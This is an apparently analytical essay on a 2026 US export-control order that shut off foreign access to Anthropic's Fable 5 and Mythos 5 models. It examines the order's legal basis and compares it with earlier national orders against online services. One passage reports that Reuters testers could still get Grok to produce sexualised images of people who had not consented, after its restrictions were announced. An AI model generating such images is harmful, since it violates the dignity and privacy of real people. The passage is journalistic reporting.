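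Anthropic had decent reasons not to build a nationality check. It called the order a misunderstanding and was in talks with officials within days, so a check that took two weeks to build might no longer have been needed when it was ready. It would have helped consumers with passports and a minority of businesses, but not most products built on the model. The company would also have needed enough permitted staff to run it. eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* says that Anthropic was working on a way to filter out foreigners in real time, but the evidence for this is thin because neither of the company's main statements mentions such a project.

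A more cynical reading is that a total cut suited Anthropic, because American customers who lost the models would complain to Washington. Legion did sue the government, but no published evidence suggests that Anthropic prolonged the outage to make a point. The cut also came at a bad time for the company to turn away paying customers, since it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public only weeks before. In its prospectus, Anthropic later warned that government actions could cost it revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

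A more likely reason is that the government wanted everyone cut off. Peter Swire, a Georgia Tech professor who advised Presidents Clinton and Obama, told Scientific American (*The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*) that officials had used export controls although "their real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans included". Swire was inferring this from outside, but it fits the demand officials had made that afternoon and the later account of Lutnick's call to Amodei. But a White House official told Axios that "we never wanted this to happen". That could mean that the government had not wanted Americans to lose the models, or just that it would have preferred Anthropic to withdraw them without an order.

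If Swire is right, offering the model only to verified Americans would have complied with the order's wording but defeated its purpose. Anthropic needed the officials behind the order to lift the control, so it had little to gain by restoring access to a model they wanted shut off.

### An order that Anthropic could follow narrowly

The letter of 26 June is a useful comparison because it involved the same department, company and model, and differed mainly in how it sorted people. Anthropic now needed to know only which accounts belonged to the organisations on Lutnick's list, and it could find this in its contracts. It told Axios it was restoring their access as quickly as possible, and it had done so by 30 June.

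The exemption for those organisations' foreign employees mattered most. Without it, each listed organisation would have had to keep its visa holders away from the model, and Anthropic would have been liable if any organisation failed to do so. The wording Axios quotes from the letter includes employees but not contractors, so a foreign contractor at a listed bank may still have needed a licence. That gap affected far fewer people, and the bank could close it.

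The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic had had two weeks to prepare and could reopen Mythos 5 to these customers with the government's written permission instead of a threat of prosecution. Lutnick's stated reason for the change also had nothing to do with whether Anthropic could tell Americans from foreigners. His letter said that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Still, Anthropic could have followed an order based on named organisations almost as easily on 12 June as on 26 June, at least for Mythos 5.

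Fable 5 had hundreds of millions of potential users and no comparable list. The letter of 12 June explained how to apply for a licence, which might have worked for Anthropic's own foreign engineers, because the company could name them. It is unclear whether Anthropic applied, or whether it offered to reopen Fable 5 to verified Americans while the talks continued. The Commerce Department has not said whether it would have accepted a filter that made some mistakes.

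## Did US law allow the order?

US law probably allowed only part of the order, though no court has decided. The Commerce Department can control a model's weights, and it has wide freedom to act by private letter. Its power to require a licence before a foreigner types a question into a model on an American server is much more doubtful, and this requirement was the part of the order that affected nearly everyone.

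### A letter instead of a rule

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs US controls on civilian exports. It usually publishes a rule that describes an item, such as a type of chip, and specifies which exports of it need a licence. An is-informed letter is quicker because it binds a company as soon as the company receives it. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

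US agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before it binds anyone. Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from that duty, and the export regulations let BIS impose a licence requirement by notifying a single company. The same exemption rules out the usual way of challenging an agency's decision in court, which became a problem for the one customer that sued.

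A letter also needs fewer approvals. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that they did not have to approve a letter like this one. According to S&P Global, he confirmed that no such review took place. The departments therefore had no formal say in whether Anthropic needed a licence, although they would have had a say in whether to grant it.

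### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act, lets his department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The Act lists a notice to one person as an example of such a control. The provision has no list of target countries, so it suits a worldwide order.

But it applies to technologies that the government has already identified, through a process that involves several departments and a public comment period. Commerce asked for comments on AI as a possible emerging technology in 2018, but that request did not identify Fable 5 as one. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House raised the point on 18 June, in a letter released by Representative Liccardo's office (2026). They asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the process and, if not, what entitled the department to skip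 it.

Lutnick's other authority was section 744.22 of the export regulations. It lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The item doesn't have to be on a control list. BIS could have used this section to tell Anthropic to keep the models from the GRU, Russia's military-intelligence agency, and from companies that buy on its behalf.

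Lutnick instead required a licence for every foreign person in the world. The requirement covered the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the models when it lost access to them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

The government can defend the wider order as a guard against diversion. A customer in Singapore may be a front for Chinese intelligence, and if neither BIS nor Anthropic can tell which customers are fronts, requiring a licence for everyone lets officials check them one by one. But almost any item could pass through almost any country, so this reasoning would mean the list of countries in section 744.22 hardly matters. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but call a licence requirement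 for every foreign person, whatever the country or use, "without precedent".

Lutnick needed an order that applied worldwide and took effect immediately. The emerging-technology provision applies worldwide but requires a public process first. The military-intelligence provision takes effect immediately but covers only a short list of countries. Both apply only if something is exported, re-exported or transferred.

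### Is answering a prompt an export?

Suppose a German in Berlin sends a prompt to Fable 5 on a server in Virginia and gets an answer. Whether this is an export depends on whether the controlled item is the weights, the answer or access to the running model.

Sending a model's weights abroad is an export in the ordinary sense. Giving them to a foreign engineer in San Francisco is probably a "deemed export", because the law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export to that person's home country. The legal case for the order was therefore strongest for Anthropic's foreign staff who worked directly with the weights.

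Commerce may also have had firm legal grounds to require a licence for copies of the weights in foreign data centres. Most of the legal commentary assumes that the weights never leave the United States, but Anthropic's default routing could send requests to servers abroad, which need their own copy. Even with that requirement, Anthropic could have answered a user in Berlin from servers in Virginia.

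Lutnick's letter went further by naming the models themselves. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations' definition of technology does include the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, long before anyone sold access to systems like Claude.

The text of a model's answer certainly reaches a user in Berlin. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and Rozenshtein says this definition arguably covers some of what a model writes. For example, if BIS controls a piece of hacking software, instructions for building it may be controlled technology, and a model that gives them to a foreigner has exported them.

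This theory avoids the question of whether the user received something, but it covers only a small share of answers, because most, such as a translated menu, contain no controlled technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick neither mentioned individual outputs nor said which controlled items they might help someone make. An order based on this theory would forbid giving foreigners certain kinds of answers, many of which Anthropic was already trying to block for everyone with classifiers.

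The order depends mostly on treating use of the model as an export of it. The rules differ for foreigners inside and outside the United States.

For someone inside the United States, such as an Indian engineer in Seattle, there must be a "release" of technology or source code. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it said that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that neither is theoretical or potential access, because it doesn't reveal the underlying technology. A Fable user sees answers on a screen and never sees the weights, the architecture or the code. Harvard Law Review calls treating this as a release "a considerable stretch".

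The regulations' treatment of ordinary software supports the same conclusion. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. Giving a foreigner in the United States controlled source code can be a deemed export, but giving them object code is not. The engineer in Seattle can therefore run a controlled program at work without a licence, even if she would need one to read its source code. A Fable user gets less than the engineer does, because the user has no copy of the program.

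That comparison doesn't help the user in Berlin, because sending object code out of the country is an export. His case depends on whether Anthropic sent him anything except an answer. BIS dealt with similar services in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to Mayer Brown, BIS consistently held that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export unless the provider also transfers technology or source code. Under that position, an American company doesn't export its design program to an architect in Toronto who runs it through her browser.

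Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and they were still on the BIS website at the end of June. An agency can reinterpret its rules, but BIS had not announced a change. A company reading its published guidance on 11 June would have concluded that it could sell foreigners access to a hosted model without a licence.

### The case for the government

Commerce's best reply may be that access to Fable gradually gives away technology through distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This argument holds if enough answers let a rival reproduce much of what Fable can do. Anthropic would have difficulty calling it far-fetched, because the company has repeatedly warned that foreign AI laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, copy its models' abilities this way.

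Harvard Law Review's answer is the object-code rule. A skilled engineer can, with a lot of work, reconstruct something like the source code from object code, but the regulations don't treat handing over object code in the United States as a release. This is a good argument from the text, although distillation may be a bigger practical threat than reverse engineering was when BIS wrote the rule. A better argument is that distillation takes an enormous number of queries, so the danger comes from a few organised customers. That would justify volume limits or a ban on suspected copiers much more easily than a ban on a Canadian who asks for help with a spreadsheet.

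The argument also creates a problem for Commerce because the regulations exempt software that its owner has published. If everyone who uses Fable receives the model, then Anthropic began giving it to the general public on 9 June, three days before the letter. Harvard Law Review considers it plausible that Anthropic could rely on this exemption. That probably has little chance of succeeding, because the company restricts what users may do with the service and has never published the weights. But Commerce would have to explain why access counts as handing over the model under one rule and not the other.

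A different argument is that the ban is needed to prevent illegal exports. If some of Fable's answers are controlled technology and the safeguards can't be trusted to block them, the only sure way to stop the illegal exports is to stop all foreign access, because nobody can apply for a licence for each answer before the model has written it. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would need an argument of this kind to justify a blanket ban.

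This seems fairly reasonable for a few days, while officials work out how bad a bypass is. After that, it depends on how well the safeguards work, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about. It also needs a threshold, because if any imperfection in the safeguards is enough, Commerce could ban foreign access to every capable American model.

In Tech Policy Press, Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, explains why officials might use export law even though it fits hosted models badly. Export law was written for things that move from one country to another, but a hosted model stays where it is while people in other countries use it. A spy who can use Fable to break into a power company doesn't need the weights. That risk is a strong reason for Congress to regulate access, but it doesn't show that Congress has already done so.

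Other laws deal with services more directly. Section 744.6 of the export regulations restricts the help, including services, that Americans may give to military intelligence in the listed countries, even if they export nothing. It would have been a firmer basis for cutting off a Chinese military customer. The Treasury already uses the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main US sanctions statute, to ban some cloud services to Russia. But that Act protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and according to Harvard Law Review, it is an even weaker basis for the June order than export law. Finding a US law that would let the government cut off a dangerous customer is much easier than finding one that would let it cut off all foreigners.

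### The lawsuit that ended early

Legion LegalTech, the California company whose Canadian developers lost access to Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. It asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction to block enforcement in the meantime. According to The Next Web, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" in its complaint, because a company that falls behind during a suspension can't catch up later. Anthropic, which was negotiating with the department, was not a party to the suit.

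Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, the emergency-powers statute and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also claimed that Fable and its answers were protected informational materials.

The case would have been harder to win than it appears from the arguments about "release". Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people usually use to challenge federal agencies. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged the Commerce Department's decision to put it on an export blacklist. The federal appeals court in Washington held that, without that Act, the company would have to show that the department had violated a clear and specific limit in the statute. An agency's interpretation can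 pass that test even if another interpretation is better.

Legion's stronger argument was probably the lack of an identification process, since Congress had spelled out the steps for one. Its argument about access was good but rested partly on BIS's own regulations and advisory opinions, which are not limits set by Congress. A judge would also have hesitated to suspend an order that the government said was protecting the country from foreign spies.

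The question was never settled, because Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped its case. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms the dismissal and quotes Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, as saying the case "was never just about Legion". If Legion had continued, the government would presumably have argued that there was nothing left to decide. Legion could have replied that Lutnick had kept the power to bring the controls back.

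No court has ruled on whether the order was lawful. Judges have ruled in Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon, which labelled the company a supply-chain risk, but those cases concern other statutes.

### What Congress and Commerce have done since

The House of Representatives had already passed a bill to give Commerce the power that the June order assumed it already had. The Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) would amend the 2018 Act to let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled American items, including through the cloud. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

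Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power today, since Congress would have little need to grant a power BIS already had. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to settle a doubt, and a vote in one chamber doesn't change what an earlier Congress enacted. The bill was still pending at the end of June. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

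Even if it passed, Commerce would need a lawful control on the model itself. The only entry for AI weights on the US control list came from President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, and Lutnick did not rely on it in June. BIS formally removed the entry in November 2026, in the document that introduced a new rule on the remote use of advanced chips.

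The chip rule took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies from getting around the limits on chip exports by renting chips in third countries. Under the new section 744.24, someone selling American chips to a data centre in Japan, for example, needs a licence if they know that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries elsewhere.

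Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing speed. An Nvidia H100 chip is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 chips. It applies to the combined total of data centres that are networked to work as one.

The licence here applies to the chips. BIS asks what the buyer will do with a physical object sent abroad, so it doesn't need to claim that renting out computing power is an export. Data centres that already serve such customers must get a licence within 90 days to continue, or "face future export restrictions". This requirement comes closer to controlling the service, but BIS is still threatening to withhold the next shipment.

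This method would not have worked against Fable, because the chips stay in Virginia when Anthropic answers a foreigner from a data centre there. The rule is also narrower than the June letter. It defines its targets by where a company has its headquarters, so it does not cover a Chinese engineer at a French firm. BIS is taking public comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

When BIS had months to prepare and had to publish its reasoning, it tied the chip rule's licence to an object that crosses a border. But treating the rule as an admission that access is not an export would be too generous to Anthropic. Morrison Foerster says that BIS also made "contestable assertions" in the rule about the legality of past arrangements in which Chinese companies used chips remotely.

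### Could Commerce send another letter?

A second letter would be easier to issue than the first because the department already has the wording, knows that the company will probably comply within hours, and has not been told by a judge to stop. Kessler told Congress in July that the restrictions on Anthropic were a step toward objective standards for reviewing frontier models across the government, according to Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*. His statement suggests that he does not think his bureau exceeded its powers.

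A second such order would probably be harder to defend. Legion's lawyers had to prepare a case within days, while the next plaintiff can start from their complaint and from months of published legal analysis. On 3 August five senators asked the administration whether it would again use export controls against foreign nationals inside the United States, and how that would be consistent with existing law. In the same letter, which Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) published, they asked what authority officials rely on when they raise the prospect of an export control to get a company to change its model.

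Commerce could strengthen its position without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a temporary control on models above a stated technical threshold, using a category it keeps for new technologies. The control would apply to every model above the threshold, and developers would know in advance which models were covered. The control would still not settle whether a foreigner who uses a covered model has received an export.

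A developer that receives the next letter will have little reason to test in court whether the law allows the order. If it keeps serving foreigners and a court later upholds the order, it faces penalties for every day it disobeyed, and possibly prosecution. If it obeys and negotiates, it may have its model back in two or three weeks, before a court has ruled. Commerce can therefore make considerable use of a power that it might lose in court.

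## Why do most national orders against online services stay national?

Most governments that restrict an online service want to change what people in their own country can do with it. The provider can generally satisfy them by blocking or altering the service there, and they often accept a filter that misses some people. If a government demands more, the provider can withdraw from that country only.

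Nobody seems to have counted how often one country's orders against online services take effect in other countries. The famous disputes probably make this look more common than it is, since a company that quietly applies an order in one country gets little news coverage.

### When one market's rule spreads

The best-known account of how one market's rules spread is Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2012). Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argued that the European Union regulates much of the world's commerce without needing treaties or other governments' cooperation. Companies adopt EU standards to sell in Europe, and many then follow them elsewhere.

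In an interview in *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) gave five conditions for one market's rules to spread to others. The market must be large, and its government must have capable regulators and want strict rules. The rules must apply to something that can't move away, such as consumers. The company must also find it better to behave the same way everywhere than to treat each market differently. Bradford calls this last condition non-divisibility and says it matters most in her theory because it explains why some rules spread and others don't.

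A company's conduct can be indivisible for legal, technical or economic reasons. A merger of two global firms is legally indivisible, because they can't merge in one country and stay separate in another. Technical indivisibility is common in data privacy, where it may be difficult to separate one market's data or product design from the rest. Economic indivisibility arises when a company could make two versions of a product but would lose the savings from making only one. Some companies could divide their conduct but choose not to, to protect their reputation.

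Bradford's theory is mainly about standards, such as how a company handles personal data, and an order to stop a service has different economics. Suppose a market state gives a provider such an order. Let *L* be the cost of obeying it for that country's users alone, *W* the cost of obeying it for everyone, and *M* what the provider would lose by leaving the country. A provider that considers only cost will choose the smallest of these, so it will apply the order worldwide only if *W* is the smallest.

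If an order sets a design standard, *W* can easily be less than *L*, because one version is cheaper to maintain than two. If it bans the whole service, *W* covers the income lost in every country, including the one that gave the order, so *W* must be larger than *M*. On cost alone, a provider should therefore never respond to a market state's ban by withdrawing worldwide.

The calculation changes when the order comes from the provider's home state, because *M* is then most of its business. If the provider also can't sort its users, as Anthropic couldn't in June 2026, *W* can be the smallest.

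### The French order against Yahoo

In 2000 French anti-racism and Jewish student groups sued Yahoo, then one of the world's largest internet companies, because people in France could view Nazi memorabilia for sale on its American auction site. Displaying such objects is an offence in France. In May a Paris judge, Jean-Jacques Gomez, ordered the company to make access to the auctions impossible. Yahoo replied that no technology could do this, and Gomez appointed three experts to find out whether that was true.

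The experts set out their figures in a report that the County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000) reproduces at length. They started with internet addresses. France's association of access providers told them that 20.57% of its members' connections used addresses that nobody could identify as French. Many of these belonged to customers of AOL, an American company whose French users appeared to be in Virginia. The association's members served 87% of people who connected from home. Multiplying the identifiable share by the members' share gives

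0.794 × 0.87 ≈ 0.69,

and the experts estimated that Yahoo could locate about 70% of French users in this way.

Two of the experts, Ben Laurie and François Wallon, suggested asking everyone with an ambiguous address to declare their nationality. They thought this and the address check together would catch nearly 90%. That would require about two thirds of the people the address check missed to answer honestly.

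The third expert, Vinton Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, objected to the declaration. He wrote that users could lie and that many would consider the question an invasion of privacy. He also asked why a French court order should oblige people all over the world to answer it. But according to Gomez, Cerf accepted at the hearing that users could be located in the proportions the report gave.

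Gomez ruled in November that this was enough. Yahoo was already showing French advertisements to visitors it believed were in France, so he rejected its claim that it could not identify them. It could also check where a buyer wanted an item delivered. He gave the company three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs (about $13,000) for each day of delay.

The case resembles the June order more than it might seem to. The experts read the May order as covering users of French nationality and anyone connecting from France, so a strict reading would have included a French citizen in Boston. Gomez avoided the problem by treating a declaration of nationality as effectively a declaration of location. He also accepted a filter that would miss one French user in ten, and he set the penalty by the day, so it did not grow with each person who got through. Anthropic had neither an allowance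 for missed users nor a penalty set by the day.

Yahoo told the court that filtering would be feasible only if the ban could be confined to French users. Otherwise, it said, people everywhere would lose access to the material, a result that "cannot be envisaged".

Weeks later, in January 2001, Yahoo chose to ban Nazi and other hate-related items from all its auctions. BBC News' *Yahoo! bans Nazi sales* (2001) reports that a spokesman denied any connection with the French ruling and said the company did not want to profit from such material. One of the groups that had sued called the ban a victory beyond its hopes, according to an Associated Press report in News On 6's *Yahoo! To Ban Nazi Artifacts* (2001).

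The timing makes the denial hard to believe entirely, but Yahoo did have other reasons. Its rival eBay was under no such order. At the time, eBay blocked these sales only where they were illegal, in countries such as France and Germany, which shows that an auction site could divide its service by country. Yet eBay also adopted a worldwide ban that May, after criticism from anti-hate groups, as *eBay Bans All Hate Item Auctions* describes. Both companies could have kept selling the items to Americans, but they decided the trade wasn't worth the damage to their reputations, which fits Bradford's point. The bans also cost them little, because *W* was the income from only one category of goods and other auctions continued.

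Yahoo still fought the order in the United States. A federal court ruled in 2001 that it would not uphold French censorship of speech that was legal in America. An appeals court reversed that decision in 2004 because the lower court had no jurisdiction over the French groups, according to the case file kept by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group.

### Two courts and one search engine

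Google has faced a French demand and a Canadian one to remove search results worldwide. It had the same tools for separating its service by country in both cases, but the courts reached opposite results.

The French dispute was about the EU's "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name. Google removed such links from its European versions, such as google.fr, but not from google.com, which people in France could also use. In 2015 CNIL, the French data protection authority, told Google to remove them from every version worldwide. Google offered instead to hide the links from anyone whose internet address appeared to be in the country of the person who had asked, whichever version they used. CNIL rejected the offer and fined the company €100,000.

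In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), ruled that EU law did not require Google to remove links from its search results worldwide. Google had to remove them from its versions for all EU countries and at least seriously discourage people in the EU from finding them through a non-EU version. The court noted that many countries don't recognise a right to have such links removed, and that others would balance privacy against access to information differently.

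The national versions of Google's search engine all used the same databases and index, but Google could still divide the service by filtering the results each user saw, without changing the index. A provider can likewise filter the outputs of a hosted AI model for each user without changing the model, so a shared system does not by itself make a service indivisible.

The court was also showing restraint, because it thought the EU had the power to go further. It said that worldwide access to a link could harm someone in Europe, and that this would justify EU legislators in requiring worldwide removal. According to the CJEU's press release, *The operator of a search engine is not required to carry out* (2019), national authorities can still order worldwide removal in a particular case after weighing the rights involved.

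The Canadian case began when Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, accused a former distributor, Datalink, of passing off Equustek's products as its own and using Equustek's trade secrets to make a competing one. Datalink ignored court orders, left the province and continued selling online. Google removed hundreds of Datalink's pages from search results on google.ca, but Datalink put up new ones, and most of its customers were outside Canada.

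In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld, by seven votes to two, an order that Google stop listing Datalink's websites anywhere in the world. Google had agreed to remove pages from google.ca, but the court considered this insufficient (Norton Rose Fulbright, *Supreme Court of Canada grants worldwide injunction*, 2017). The majority reasoned that "The Internet has no borders — its natural habitat is global" (Goodmans, *Global Effects of Google's Interlocutory Injunction*). The majority also thought the change would hardly inconvenience Google, which could make it "with ease" from wherever it controlled the search engine (Law Times, *Injunction with worldwide effect was only to way to protect against irreparable*).

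The difference between the two rulings has more to do with where the harm occurs than with technology. A person in Lyon who wants an old story hidden from neighbours and employers gets most of that protection from a filter that works in Europe. Equustek was losing sales to buyers around the world, so a filter that covered only Canada would have left most of the harm in place. An order is more likely to reach beyond one country if people anywhere can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. The US government feared that foreign spies would use Fable, a harm that could come from anywhere.

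Google could obey Canada's order worldwide because it only had to remove a few websites from an index of billions, which cost far less than leaving Canada would have. A state whose leverage is access to its market can therefore get a worldwide result if it asks for something small enough. Canada could not have used the same leverage to make Google close its search engine worldwide.

Google then asked a federal court in California for protection from the Canadian order. In November 2017 Judge Edward Davila held the order unenforceable in the United States because American law protects search engines that list other people's websites, according to EFF's *US Federal Court Rejects Global Search Order* (2017). EFF had warned that countries with weaker protection for speech would copy Canada and "effectively edit the Internet". That worry is reasonable, because if every country could remove whatever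 it wanted from everyone's results, people would see only what no government had objected to.

Despite the American ruling, the court in British Columbia refused in 2018 to withdraw its order. In a passage quoted by the Wikipedia article *Google Inc v Equustek Solutions Inc*, it reasoned that the American decision only stopped people from enforcing the order in US courts. A Canadian court could still give orders to a company under its jurisdiction, so Google still risked penalties in Canada.

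### Local blocks and wider repairs

Italy's action against ChatGPT is the closest precedent for a state switching off a leading AI model. At the end of March 2023, the country's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. It said OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data, told people too little about it, and did not check users' ages.

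OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the same day the Garante announced the order and offered refunds to paying subscribers there, while users in other countries kept their access. OpenAI had no more notice than Anthropic would have three years later, but it only had to identify which country users were in.

Some people in Italy got around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared thousands of software developers in Italy with others in Europe. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, more people in Italy used tools that disguise their location. The Garante did not treat each person who got around the block as a new violation by OpenAI, and a company that has made an honest effort to block a country can usually expect the same tolerance.

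ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. By then OpenAI had explained its use of data more clearly and added an age check for Italian users. It let people throughout Europe object to the use of their data for training. That week it also gave users everywhere a setting that kept their conversations out of training, though it did not attribute this to Italy. The ban stayed in Italy, but some of the changes applied elsewhere too. This fits the arithmetic of *L* and *W*, since a ban costs more with each country added, while a privacy setting costs little to offer to everyone once built.

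In January 2026 several governments acted against Grok, the AI model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of X, Musk's social network, had been asking Grok to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia followed a day later, and the Philippines did so within the week. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X, and California's attorney general opened one into xAI.

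The three governments blocked Grok by telling internet providers in their own countries to stop connecting people to it, so xAI did not have to sort its users by country or do anything else. A block of this kind can't spread to other countries, because an internet provider in Jakarta has no customers in Madrid. It is also fairly easy to get around. All three governments lifted their blocks within about three weeks, after assurances from xAI.

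X made wider changes in the middle of this, on 14 January. It said the Grok account on X would no longer let any user, anywhere, edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. It also said it would stop people generating new images of that kind, but only where they were illegal. X thus set both a worldwide rule and a national one for the same product and much the same harm.

X could evidently have limited both restrictions to certain countries, so technical constraints don't explain why it applied one worldwide. By then the company was facing regulators on several continents, including one in California, and very bad publicity. It is impossible to say which of these mattered most, and no single government can take credit. The worldwide restriction also didn't always work. After it was announced, Reuters reporters testing Grok could still sometimes get it to make sexualised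 images of people who they said had not consented.

### A British demand for everyone's backups

The United Kingdom's demand to Apple was aimed at users everywhere from the beginning. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to create a way to read encrypted iCloud backups, including those of people outside Britain. The backups used Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature under which only the user holds the keys. Apple cannot read these files, so it could not comply without redesigning the system. British law prevented the company from confirming that the order existed.

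Later that month Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain and said existing users there would eventually have to turn it off. It repeated that it had never built a back door into its products and never would. Apple's decision left its British customers worse off but did not change backups elsewhere.

Apple could easily withdraw the feature from Britain alone, but that was not what the government reportedly wanted. The withdrawal gave officials a legal route to British users' backups without helping them read anyone else's. To obey in full, Apple would have had to weaken a promise to customers in every country, and criminals might find a back door created for one government, or other governments might demand access to it. *W* was therefore very large. Apple chose the local withdrawal and challenged the order before a British tribunal.

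The US government also took Apple's side. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access that would affect Americans. The Financial Times reported in October that British officials had issued a new order in September, limited to British users. If both reports are right, a worldwide demand became a national one after a few months of pressure from Apple's home country.

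### Orders that name one customer

Some orders target a person or company wherever they are. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the British prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The sanctions made it illegal for American companies to provide Khan with most services. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

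Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in June that the company had not stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. Microsoft also said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection of the sanctioned official, Khan. These statements don't establish whether Microsoft disconnected him or the court did so under pressure to protect everyone else's service. Either way, the rest of the court's staff kept their email.

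The Khan case shows that an order from a provider's home state can reach far beyond that state's borders without affecting many people. The United States could reach Khan, a British citizen in the Netherlands, because an American company provided his email. The order affected only him because it named him, and a provider can find one named account in a few minutes.

Nayara Energy is a stranger case because the sanctions came from a market state. Nayara runs a large oil refinery in India, and the Russian state oil company Rosneft owns about 49% of it. The EU sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025. Four days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services, though neither the United States nor India had imposed such sanctions. Nayara complained to the Delhi High Court that Microsoft had acted on its own reading of EU law, and Microsoft restored the services on about 30 July.

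EU sanctions generally bind companies incorporated in the EU and business done there, so they don't automatically bind an American company serving an Indian one. Microsoft has never fully explained why it cut off Nayara, an Indian customer, but it has subsidiaries in Europe and does far more business there than with Nayara, so it may have seen this as the safer course. After Nayara sued, Microsoft also had to consider its position in India, and it reversed the decision within days.

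### The cases side by side

| Case | Who gave the order | What line it drew | Could the firm divide the service? | How far the effect spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo auctions, 2000 | French court | Place, and on the experts' reading nationality | Yes, for an estimated 70–90% of French users | Worldwide, by Yahoo's own decision |
| Google and the right to be forgotten, 2015–2019 | French regulator, which the EU court limited | Product: links in every version worldwide, cut back to EU versions | Yes, by version and internet address | The EU |
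| Google and Equustek, 2017 | Canadian courts | Product: named websites, everywhere | Yes, but the court wanted a worldwide change | Worldwide on its terms, but unenforceable in the US |
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Italian regulator | Place | Yes, by country | Italy for the block, further for some repairs |
| Apple backups, 2025 | UK government | Product worldwide, later reportedly British users only | Yes, by withdrawing the feature locally | The UK |
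| Grok blocks, 2026 | Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines | Place | Governments did it through local internet providers | Those three countries |
| Grok's image rules, 2026 | No single order; pressure from many regulators | Product | Yes, by country | Partly worldwide, partly only where the images were illegal |
| Microsoft and Khan, 2025 | US government | Person | Yes, by account | One person; who disconnected him is disputed |
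| Microsoft and Nayara, 2025 | EU, as Microsoft applied its sanctions | Company | Yes, by customer | One company, for about eight days |

When an effect spread in these cases, it was because a court insisted on a worldwide change or the company preferred one, not because the company was unable to divide its service. The cases therefore support Bradford's remarks about reputation better than her point about technical indivisibility, which they hardly test. The Anthropic withdrawal is a better example of indivisibility, although the US government's wishes may also have contributed to it.

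Whether an order stays national also depends on how it defines what it covers. Companies had workable ways to act on a place, a product or a named customer. No government in the table made a company sort all its users by citizenship, and the one court that came close accepted location as a substitute. Bradford expected geo-blocking to make worldwide effects rarer, and it probably has for orders based on place, but it doesn't help with orders based on nationality. Since August 2026, the EU has been able to restrict AI models in its own market. Such a restriction would normally be based on place, and providers already know how to comply with that.

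### Control of a hub

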